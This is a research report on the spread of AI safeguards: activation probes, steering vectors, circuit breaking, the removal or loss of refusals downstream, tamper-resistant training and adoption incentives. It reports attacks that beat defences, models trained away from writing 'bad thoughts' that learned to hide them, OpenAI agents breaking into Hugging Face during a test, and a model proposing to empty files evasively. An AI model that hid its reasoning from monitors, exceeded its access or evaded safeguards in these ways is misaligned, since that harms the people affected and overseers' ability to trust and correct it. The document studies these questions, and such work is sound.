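Anthropic reported its own system in the same month, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A linear probe reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores every exchange. If the score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier built from a smaller Claude model also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In tests on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. People spent an estimated 1,736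 hours attacking the system with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

Anthropic's paper calls the December trial a "shadow deployment", which normally means a system records its verdicts without acting on them. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's post for general readers, calls it a deployment. Google's paper is therefore the safer source to cite for the first confirmed use in a product. Anthropic's post also says the technique builds on the company's own interpretability research, while its paper cites Alain and Bengio, Zou and colleagues, and McKenzie and colleagues.

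Confirmed use of probes then grew quickly. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new probes for detecting hacking alongside Claude Opus 4.6, and said that Anthropic "may" start blocking traffic in real time. By June, Anthropic was blocking traffic this way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a probe that screens all of Fable 5's traffic for hacking and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench after an average of 27 turns. Two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, have "newly added activation classifiers" that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it.

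Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text, because an attacker has less control over a model's activations than over its words. Anthropic's attack tests support this for weapons questions, but Google's results for hacking are much less reassuring. The subject may explain part of the difference, because hacking requests are often legitimate, while few people have an innocent reason to ask exactly how to make a nerve agent.

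The improved designs have since returned to an open-weight developer. In November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe for Reflection AI's Beam, using a variant of Anthropic's training loss, and compared their design with Google's (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). They replaced the usual linear readout with a small network that remembers earlier parts of the conversation. In long hacking sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3 detected 72.7% by reading the text. Both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. Running the probe on an extra chip slowed Beam's output by 0.6%. The designs took ten months to reach an open-weight developer, only slightly longer than the two to nine months that capability techniques took, but whoever hosts the model still has to choose to run the probe.

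### Steering vectors and persona vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Turner and colleagues demonstrated the method in August 2023 on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-2 XL.

Persona vectors apply it to character traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Chen and colleagues introduced them in July 2025 in a project connected with Anthropic, using open-weight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The procedure starts with a description of the trait in ordinary language:

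1. A language model turns the description into questions and opposing instructions, some that encourage the trait and some that discourage it.
2. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. The software averages the activations for the answers that show the trait and for those that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first.

The result is the persona vector, *v*. Software can measure how far the model's activations, *h*, point along *v*, or change the trait by replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a negative α suppresses the trait, so a developer can counteract unwanted changes from fine-tuning without retraining the model. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the shift along *v* during fine-tuning correlated strongly with the change in the trait (0.76 to 0.97). *Playing Devil's Advocate*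 (2026) found that ready-made persona vectors reduce sycophancy about as well as vectors built for that purpose.

The closest confirmed use by a closed lab is in auditing. Anthropic monitored internal activations on a large scale while examining Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that model's system card, an automated search picked out training transcripts with unusually strong internal signals. In one transcript, a signal that Anthropic associates with guilt and shame appeared as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. Anthropic also used vectors for emotions and for "rigor" to study destructive actions, and found that positive emotions made such actions more likely.

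These vectors are closely related to persona vectors, so the lag for this family of methods is about nine months. But the researchers used the vectors to audit a model, and nothing suggests that persona vectors were applied to customers' requests. An audit can affect what a company releases, but it doesn't intervene in a conversation as Google's probes can.

Steering did reach a product in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. The model's system card described measures to make it less effective at helping people build frontier language models, including steering vectors, changes to the prompt and lightweight fine-tuning. Anthropic would not tell users when the measures applied. Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Two days later Anthropic replaced the measures with a safeguard that hands such requests to an Opus model,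 and an update to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) noted that the safeguards were no longer silent.

Anthropic said it adopted these measures for safety, because it worried about speeding up developers who might lack comparable safeguards. The measures also protected it from competitors, and Anthropic calls them "competitive use safeguards" in another section of its card. I consider this weak evidence that a safety technique spread, because although the method came from open research, Anthropic used it to make a model less useful to rivals and dropped it almost at once.

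### Circuit breaking

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the best-known method for disrupting harmful activity inside a model. The researchers retrained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on two kinds of text. For harmful answers, training minimised

max(0, cos(*h*₀, *h*₁)),

where *h*₀ is the original model's activations and *h*₁ is the retrained model's. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the retrained model's activations turn away from whatever the original used to write the harmful answer. For harmless answers, training minimised the distance between *h*₀ and *h*₁, to preserve the model's other abilities. The retrained model may begin a harmful answer, but it soon lapses into nonsense or breaks off.

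In the original tests, circuit breaking cut compliance with harmful requests by almost 90%. Human attackers did much better than the automated attacks used in those tests. In August 2024, Li and colleagues at Scale AI reported that people who spread an attack over several messages got past circuit breaking and similar defences on more than 70% of HarmBench's harmful behaviours.

Some of the inventors of circuit breaking founded Gray Swan, a company that used the method in Cygnet, a modified Llama 3. No developer of a leading closed model seems to have said that it uses circuit breaking. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic cite the method, under its earlier name of short-circuiting, but only as related work. The citation shows that they knew of the method, but it is little evidence of how Anthropic trained Claude.

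The circuit-breaker paper also tested a probe that looks for harmful activations without changing them, which is closer to what closed developers later adopted. They probably had good reason to prefer it, since a probe, like a guard model, leaves the main model unchanged, while circuit breaking requires retraining the model and checking that nothing else got worse. Open-weight developers have more reason to want circuit breaking, because the change is in the weights and users can't simply leave it off. But O'Brien and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can undo it.

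### How the lags compare

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best capability technique for comparison. Stanford researchers developed it on small open-weight models, and a closed developer later confirmed using it.

| Technique | First test on open-weight models | First confirmed closed use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for harmful requests | October 2023 | January 2026 (Google's Gemini) | 27 months |
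| Steering vectors | August 2023 | June 2026 (Anthropic's Fable 5, for two days) | 34 months |
| Persona vectors | July 2025 | April 2026 (related vectors, in an audit) | 9 months |
| Circuit breaking | June 2024 | None confirmed | At least 30 months |
| DPO (capability) | May 2023 | December 2024 (OpenAI's fine-tuning service) | 19 months |

Probes took eight months longer than DPO to be adopted, but they also needed more work. DPO was ready to use when it was published, whereas the probes of 2023 would have missed nearly every attack inside a long prompt. McKenzie and colleagues published their short-window design in June 2025, seven months before Google's paper. If the probes in Gemini use something similar, a closed developer adopted a workable design about as fast as open-weight developers adopt capability techniques.

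A single capability technique is a poor baseline, and secrecy makes the comparison worse. Closed labs may adopt a technique from open research before they disclose it, which lengthens the measured lag. This probably affects probes less than most training methods. Announcing a probe reassures customers and governments, and describing its design gives little away because attackers still don't have the trained probe. A rival couldn't simply reuse it either, because each probe is tied to the activations of a particular model version, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out. Closed developers have much less reason to reveal training methods such as DPO or circuit breaking. The true lag for DPO could therefore be far below 19 months, which would make probes look slower by comparison.

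## How often safeguards are removed, lost or kept downstream

By early 2026, people were publishing several hundred new open-weight models a month with the safeguards deliberately removed. By the available counts, such models still make up only about 1% of models on Hugging Face. Safeguards may be lost by accident more often. In one 2026 experiment, 61% of fine-tuning runs on harmless data clearly weakened a model's refusals, though the share depended heavily on the kind of data.

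### Two counts of deliberate removal

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 language models on Hugging Face that lacked effective safeguards. They collected 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and traced which models and datasets each one came from. They then ran a classifier that relied partly on these origins. For example, it would probably flag a model fine-tuned on a dataset of harmful answers even if the model's page didn't mention safety.

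In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results. It found 3,471 original models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, and 547 merges, which combine the weights of several models.

| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Models published | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
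| What counts | Any language model without effective safeguards | Deliberate removal only |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Other models | 2,951 | 4,018 |
| Total | 11,598 | 12,182 |

The totals are close partly by chance. Lin and colleagues include models that never had safeguards, such as the original Mistral 7B, so their total overstates removal. 10a Labs leaves those models out, but its search ran eight months longer and covered a period of rapid growth. At least two-thirds of the models in each count are compressed copies, so the number of times someone removed a safeguard is much lower than either total.

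To check some of their results, Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models they had classed as lacking safeguards. On average, these models answered 69% of the requests without a recognisable refusal, compared with 23% for 22 models classed as having safeguards. So removal is often incomplete, and the original safeguards were not very strict. 10a Labs did not check its classifier against human judgement, so the classifier's error rate is unknown. 10a Labs cites a third count, by Sokhansanj, of 8,608 models that complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

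10a Labs found that the average number of new originals rose from about 89 a month up to October 2025 to about 338 a month after that. It attributes much of the rise to a tool, released that autumn, that lets people without specialist knowledge make them. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, people were still making about 155 a month in other ways, well above the earlier average. Some of those may also have come from the tool, because the pages for about a fifth of all originals didn't indicate the method used.

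### Why copies outlast the original

If Hugging Face or the author removes a model, copies that other people have uploaded stay online, and people keep any copies they have saved privately. Many people need a compressed version to run a model on a home computer, so volunteers make these versions in several formats and upload them to their own accounts. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original.

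Copies also spread to sites that Hugging Face doesn't control. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied, or 33%, on at least one of five other hosting platforms. Hugging Face mostly relies on users to report problems, and only 16.5% of the models carried its label for content unsuitable for all audiences.

The number of copies per original varies widely around the average of 2.4. One producer's 192 originals account for roughly 1,800 of the copies, while other producers' originals have about two each. Three accounts published 52% of the copies, so a hosting site could remove far more copies by acting against a few accounts than by deleting originals one at a time. One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but 10a Labs says copies of those models still circulate.

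### Models, downloads and applications

Lin and colleagues compare their 11,598 models with a total of more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, a share of 1.7%. But that total dates from June 2024, a year before they finished collecting models. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found 1.92 million models on the site in August 2025, which lowers the share to 0.6%.

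Neither percentage is a true rate of removal. Lin and colleagues screened only their 17,104 candidates, so they will have missed some models without safeguards. The 1.92 million also includes many models that don't chat, such as image classifiers, which have no refusals to remove. The right denominator would be the number of derivatives made from models that originally had safeguards.

Downloads give a better idea of use, because only 8% of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had more than 10,000. The average was 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. However, seven of the ten most downloaded models were Mistral's and EleutherAI's own releases, from which nobody had removed anything, and these account for about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total.

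To calculate the remaining downloads as a share of all language model downloads, a researcher would need the total for the same period. *The ATOM Report* (2026) draws on daily download counts for every public model on Hugging Face since July 2025, so a researcher could calculate the share for recent months. The researcher would also have to trace long chains of derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two modifications away from the original.

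10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to such a model, and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious. That is roughly 1% of the 167,959 GitHub projects that Jewitt and colleagues found whose code loads a Hugging Face model. The percentage is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two studies used different search rules and dates. Lin and colleagues reviewed projects by hand and found 229 that used such models, of which 14 were for malicious services.

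| What is counted | Without safeguards | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that Lin and colleagues screened | 11,598 | 17,104 | 68% |
| All Hugging Face models, June 2024 | 11,598 | 700,000 | 1.7% |
| All Hugging Face models, August 2025 | 11,598 | 1.92 million | 0.6% |
| Downloads | About 179 million | All language-model downloads in the same period | Not calculated |
| GitHub projects | 1,643 | 167,959 | About 1% |
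| Web apps advertising uncensored services | 52 | 65 | 80% |

The first and last rows have high shares because the researchers searched specifically for models and apps of this kind. The 65 web apps are the ones whose underlying models Lin and colleagues could identify.

The number of new applications doesn't closely follow the number of new models. According to 10a Labs, new GitHub projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Most of that rise came before the jump in new models, while compressed models were becoming easier to install. The number of people who use models without safeguards may therefore depend more on convenience than on how many such models exist.

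### Loss through ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless and the developer wants to keep them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes early experiments on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat. Both gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on general-purpose instructions. Closed models can therefore also lose safeguards by accident, although their developer can test a customer's fine-tuned model before allowing its use.

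In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning on harmless data affected refusals in newer models. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Three of their five datasets contained general instructions, including one about programming, and the other two contained school maths problems and medical exam questions. They sent each version 288 harmful requests and counted its refusals as weakened if its compliance rate was at least ten percentage points higher than the original model's.

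| Fine-tuning data | Versions | Refusals weakened |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 90 | 81 (90%) |
| Maths or medical questions | 48 | 3 (6%) |
| Total | 138 | 84 (61%) |

The overall figure of 61% depends on the mix of datasets. If a share *s* of real fine-tuning projects used general instructions and the rest used narrow tasks, the expected share with weakened refusals would be

0.90*s* + 0.06(1 − *s*).

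With *s* = 0.2, that would be about 23%. The 61% is not an estimate of the rate among published models, because the researchers chose the data and made all the models.

Some of the losses were large. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. Light fine-tuning on general instructions, which trains only a small set of added weights, raised this to between 34% and 59%. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, raised it to between 54% and 84%. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 points, 9 of them within the first 200 training examples.

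A developer can't rely on someone else's result, even for the same model and data. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, and harmful compliance differed by up to 26 points between seeds. In four of 40 combinations of model and dataset, only some of the runs crossed the ten-point threshold.

Fine-tuning on narrow tasks may also be less safe than the table suggests. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B kept its refusals after fine-tuning on a collection of maths problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same model on the same collection substantially reduced its safety. Differences in training settings or safety tests could explain the conflict, but a developer who fine-tunes a model on maths still has to test its refusals afterwards.

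The fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. Cao and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each original model's activations at the end of the user's request, then used it unchanged on the fine-tuned versions. The probe separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138, including models that complied with most of the harmful ones. A host that runs such a probe could therefore keep a working safeguard after the model's own refusals have weakened. But in the weakened models, a probe that read the last token before the answer typically missed 39% of harmful requests at its original threshold, while one at the end of the request missed at most 3%.

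### Compression and merging

Language models are usually compressed by quantization, which stores their numbers with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Its effect on refusals depends on the model. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested how often five models refused harmful medical requests. Two lost a substantial share of their refusals at 4 bits. One of the two, Qwen2.5-7B, kept its medical knowledge better than any other model tested, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would have missed the problem.

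Compression can also make a model refuse more. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. More refusals aren't always an improvement, because the model may also be refusing harmless requests.

A model can stop refusing harmful requests even when its host hasn't changed the weights. Some hosts save memory by compressing the cache in which a running model stores its processing of the conversation so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested how this compression affects refusals by measuring the percentage of 320 harmful HarmBench prompts that each model refused.

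| Model | Uncompressed | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9 | 49.7 | 32.8 | 16.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 34.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.6 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 18.4 |

Compression to 4 bits barely changed total refusal rates, but it did change some individual answers. DeepSeek-7B complied with 13.3% of the prompts it had previously refused, which alone would have lowered its refusal rate by about seven points. The rate fell by only two points because the model also began to refuse prompts it had previously answered. Comparing only the totals would therefore miss most of the lost refusals.

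There is less evidence on merging. Lin and colleagues tested 12 merged models from their collection and found that they answered 66% of harmful requests, compared with 62% for the models they came from. In one case, merging a model that answered 85% with one that answered 47% produced a model that answered 58%. A safeguarded model can therefore lose some of its refusals when merged with an unsafeguarded one. These figures don't show what happens when all the original models have safeguards, because Lin and colleagues chose merges they had already classed as lacking safeguards.

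### What happens to licences and documentation

Licence terms and documentation can show the next developer what the original developer tested and which uses it prohibited, but they can't stop a model from answering a harmful request.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The stated licence changed in 15% of 320,065 pairs of a model and its derivative. Most of the changes were to looser terms. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the terms. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such bans.

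If each derivative had an 85% chance of keeping its parent's licence, independently at each generation, about 61% would still have the original licence after three generations.

Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative model's card, the page that describes the model, was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives' cards contained phrases such as "automatically generated". They measured the cards' length, so their results don't show how much of the missing text concerned safety.

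Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that, of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, 75% had safety information in their cards and 21% had an acceptable use policy. These figures pool original models and derivatives, so they don't show how much a derivative inherits, but they do show that there is often little to inherit. Many safety sections contain only a general warning, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without test results.

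Sometimes a policy exists but doesn't reach the people who download the model. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19% of the 500 models, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights to use and modify them. Chae and colleagues think a separate policy would be hard to enforce against someone who relied on that licence.

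Developers often drop licence terms and copyright notices when they build applications from models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of model-to-application transitions dropped restrictive terms. Licences written specifically for AI models, which often ban harmful uses, were kept in only 0.4% of cases. A 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues found that only 5.75% of applications using permissively licensed models with complete copyright notices kept those notices. Copyright notices are not safety information, but developers who drop a notice that the licence requires are unlikely to keep an optional safety warning.

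### How many derivatives keep their safeguards

None of these counts or experiments shows how often the derivatives people use keep their safeguards. Cao and colleagues come closest. They found that 39% of their fine-tuned models stayed within ten points of the original's rate of harmful compliance, but nobody had chosen to publish or use those models. Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 found large differences between two hosts of the same weights, but two hosts are far too few to estimate a rate for hosting services.

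A proper survey would be affordable. To estimate a share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs at most

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

randomly chosen derivatives. Lin and colleagues put the time to install a model at ten minutes or more, so installing all 385 would take about 64 hours. Drawing the sample in proportion to downloads would make the result reflect use instead of the number of uploads.

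The researcher would also have to test each derivative's parent. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, Mistral's Ministral 8B complied with 24% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning. A derivative that complied at the same rate would have kept all of its parent's safeguards and still be fairly unsafe. The test would also need to include harmless requests, as any comparison of refusals does.

How often safeguards survive downstream probably differs by technique, since data filtering withstands retraining better than post-training safeguards do. Most products that use open-weight image models lack the watermark supplied with the model.

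### Training that resists removal

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive changes to the weights. Tse and colleagues describe the aim as making removal closer in effort to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. One approach simulates hostile fine-tuning during safety training so that the model learns refusals that are harder to undo.

Inventors of defences against hostile fine-tuning often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). When other researchers tested these defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

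Hossain and colleagues ran a common set of tests on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences such as circuit breaking. They used StrongREJECT to score how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1. They also required each modified model to keep at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test, because a model that has lost most of its knowledge is of little use to an attacker. Under these conditions, all 21 models reached a harmfulness score of at least 0.74.

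One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Most of the 21 models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to modify.

These defences may be more useful against accidents than against attackers. After harmless fine-tuning, one defended version of Llama 3 8B had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. A developer can also protect refusals during fine-tuning itself. When a model was fine-tuned on maths problems, the method in *RefusalGuard* kept much more of its safety than ordinary fine-tuning did, and the maths results were competitive. A closed developer could use such a method for every customer of its fine-tuning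 service, but an open-weight developer can only recommend it.

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the weights released by DeepSeek, Google, Meta, xAI and Z.AI. Its review did not cover Alibaba or Mistral, and OpenAI had not yet released gpt-oss. These safeguards did badly in Hossain and colleagues' tests, so the developers may have decided that they weren't worth the loss of capability.

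The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more positive, saying that major developers are now adopting techniques for tamper resistance. But it uses the term broadly, to include data filtering and defences against jailbreaks. Its example is OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss, which tested what the model could do, not whether its refusals survived. The report also calls the real-world effectiveness of these techniques uncertain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists tamper resistance as a research goal, and says researchers don't yet know how to rigorously estimate the worst a modified model might do.

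## Why safety techniques might spread differently

Four explanations could account for why safety techniques spread unevenly. Developers may gain little from protecting strangers. Some safeguards need a server the developer controls. Outsiders can rarely see whether a safeguard works. Open-weight developers also differ from closed ones in country, money and policy, so openness itself may matter less than it seems.

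Comparing open-weight and closed models from the same company helps separate these explanations. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests about as well as a similar closed model, but left filtering and monitoring to whoever hosts it. That those two safeguards need a server seems to be the best explanation for the difference.

### Protecting people who don't pay

A company adopts a technique when it expects to gain more than it spends. Capability techniques attract customers or cut running costs. Many safeguards mostly benefit people who never use the model, such as patients at a hospital that a criminal would otherwise have used the model to hack. The company therefore has less reason to adopt these safeguards, unless customers, courts or bad publicity make it bear some of the harm.

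In symbols, a company gains from a safeguard if

*b* + *s* × *h* > *c*,

where *b* is what the safeguard is worth to paying customers, *h* is the harm it can be expected to prevent, *s* is the share of that harm the company would otherwise bear, and *c* is the cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million, prevents $20 million of harm and does nothing for customers. If the company would bear 2% of the harm, it gains $400,000 and loses money overall, although the safeguard is worth twenty times its cost to society. It would adopt the safeguard only if its share rose above 5%.

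Other developers' releases can also reduce *h*. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open-weight model scored close to a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be dangerous. This argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, they will all end up with the standards of the least careful one.

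Everett Rogers, a communication scholar who studied how new ideas spread, found the same reluctance towards "preventive innovations", which people adopt now to avoid something unwanted later. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, Rogers (2002) attributes their slow spread partly to the delay before any reward. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives the examples of flood insurance and burglar alarms, whose buyers are best off if no flood or burglary ever happens.

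*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003) describes how slowly the British Navy adopted a remedy for scurvy, which once killed more sailors than warfare did. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the crew of one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 sailors on the other three ships had died by the middle of the voyage. The Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795, 194 years later, though it readily accepted new guns and ships in the meantime.

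Each main method of refusal training reached some open-weight model within five months, sooner than the comparison with preventive innovations would suggest. The navy was slow to prevent scurvy even though the disease was killing its own crews, so by that comparison, safeguards that protect strangers should spread even more slowly.

Safety techniques may spread differently partly because many of them, such as training models to resist hijacking, also please customers. OpenAI reports in a September 2026 safety overview that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. This is the company's own account, but if one round of training can do both, *b* is well above zero and safety and profit mostly stop conflicting.

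Given this objection, the incentive explanation applies only to safeguards that customers dislike or don't notice, such as text watermarks and the removal of weapons material from training data. Those safeguards did spread slowly. Moonshot's hacking filter fits the explanation less well, because the company voluntarily made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at a skill that security teams pay for.

### Safeguards that need a server

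The control explanation has three premises:

1. Guard models, monitoring and account bans work only while somebody runs them.
2. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model without involving the developer.
3. Some of those people lack the money, the data or the wish to run the safeguards themselves.

If all three premises are true, publishing weights spreads a model's abilities without spreading these safeguards. In its document on gpt-oss, OpenAI accepts the first two. It calls the document a model card instead of a system card because other people will build the systems, and it warns that some of them will need to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own services.

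A company may not use the control it has over its models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test for which OpenAI evidently did not have the safeguards from its public services fully in place. OpenAI later tried those safeguards on the same situation and concluded that they would probably have prevented the break-in.

The third premise is the weakest, because much open-weight use passes through someone else's server. OpenRouter is a service that forwards requests to models on many hosts. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most text through it in August 2026 were open-weight. Any of those hosts could run a filter. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier they could use for this, though Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes it as best suited to cases where accuracy matters more than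 speed. For commercial hosts, the obstacle is often a lack of incentive. Only people who run models on their own machines are beyond the reach of such filters.

Developers can also build some safeguards into the weights, as they do with refusal training and data filtering. Readable reasoning is a less obvious example. OpenAI had found that models trained not to write down "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave, so it did not train gpt-oss this way. It hoped that hosts would monitor the model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The reasoning is readable in every unmodified copy, but it works as a safeguard only if someone monitors it.

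### What outsiders can see

People adopt a new idea more readily when they can see it working for someone else, a property Rogers calls observability. In California, for instance, solar water heaters often appeared in clusters of three or four on one block, while many blocks had none. Rogers says that innovations consisting only of information are harder to observe and spread more slowly.

Capability gains are easy to observe. Kimi K3 debuted in first place on a public ranking of models that write website code, and every competitor could see that the same day. Safety gains are harder to observe because when a safeguard works, an attack fails or never starts, and usually only the host knows.

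Even published safety scores can reveal very little. On OpenAI's standard test of forbidden requests, gpt-oss-120b and the closed o4-mini and GPT-4o all gave safe answers at least 95% of the time in every category. OpenAI said the test no longer gave a useful signal and introduced a harder one based on realistic conversations. A rival can't easily use another company's test to show that it has caught up.

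Developers also keep some details secret to hinder attackers, but the basic ideas have spread. Anthropic and Google described their probes in detail, and Reflection AI's model had a probe ten months later.

Government testing is the main challenge to this explanation. CAISI published a detailed account of what GLM-5.2 refused, and Z.AI then said it had trained its next model to reject malicious tasks. If the publicity prompted that training, then testing can make safety visible, and developers respond to that visibility. But Z.AI may have planned the training anyway.

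Poor visibility could explain why safety techniques spread more slowly than capability techniques, but not why open-weight models would have fewer safeguards than closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test its refusals thousands of times, whereas a closed provider can restrict testing or ban the tester's account. Open-weight safeguards should therefore be easier to observe, which would give their developers more reason to improve them.

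### Country, money and company policy

Openness may have little to do with a difference in safeguards between open-weight and closed models, although the explanations so far assume that it matters. Most leading closed models come from rich American companies, while seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's top ten come from China. If a company's country, money and policies affect its safeguards, they could account for the difference.

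Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model, Claude Opus 4, might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons. DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1 the same month. R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on combined capability benchmarks but came with few restrictions. Özcan and colleagues note that these benchmarks don't match Anthropic's measures of risk. The companies differ in country, wealth and policy as well as openness, so the example can't show which of these differences mattered.

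Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes a wide range of Chinese companies that develop open-weight models, with substantial government support but no proven way to profit from the models' adoption. A company that earns little from a model has less to spend on testing it. National content rules also influence Chinese developers' priorities.

Company policy matters even among developers that publish weights. OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its tests of gpt-oss, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open-weight models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Openness can't explain that difference, and country can't fully explain such differences either, since the American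 company Reflection AI released Beam without filters for specific kinds of harm, such as weapons.

A company that changes its release policy could provide a cleaner test. Stanford HAI notes that Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, used to keep its models closed but has begun publishing the weights of some flagship models. A researcher could compare Baidu's safeguards before and after the change, with the company and country unchanged.

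### OpenAI and Google on both sides

Comparing open-weight and closed models from the same company is another way to hold country, money and much of company policy constant. The table compares OpenAI's gpt-oss with its GPT models, and Google's open-weight Gemma models with its closed Gemini models.

| Safeguard | gpt-oss (open-weight) | GPT (closed) | Gemma (open-weight) | Gemini (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
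| Safety filtering of training data | Yes, including weapons text | Yes, including weapons text | Yes, weapons text not specified | Yes, weapons text not specified |
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Input and output filters | Separate download | Run by OpenAI | Separate download | Run by Google |
| Monitoring and account bans | Left to hosts | Yes | Left to hosts | Yes |
| Restricted access to advanced hacking abilities | No | Yes | No | Not confirmed |
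| Text watermark | No | None announced | Code available to hosts | Yes |

Google first released its downloadable filter, a family of guard models called ShieldGemma, in 2024. OpenAI restricts the use of GPT-6 Astra for hacking, and first offered the model's most advanced security functions to a group of testers.

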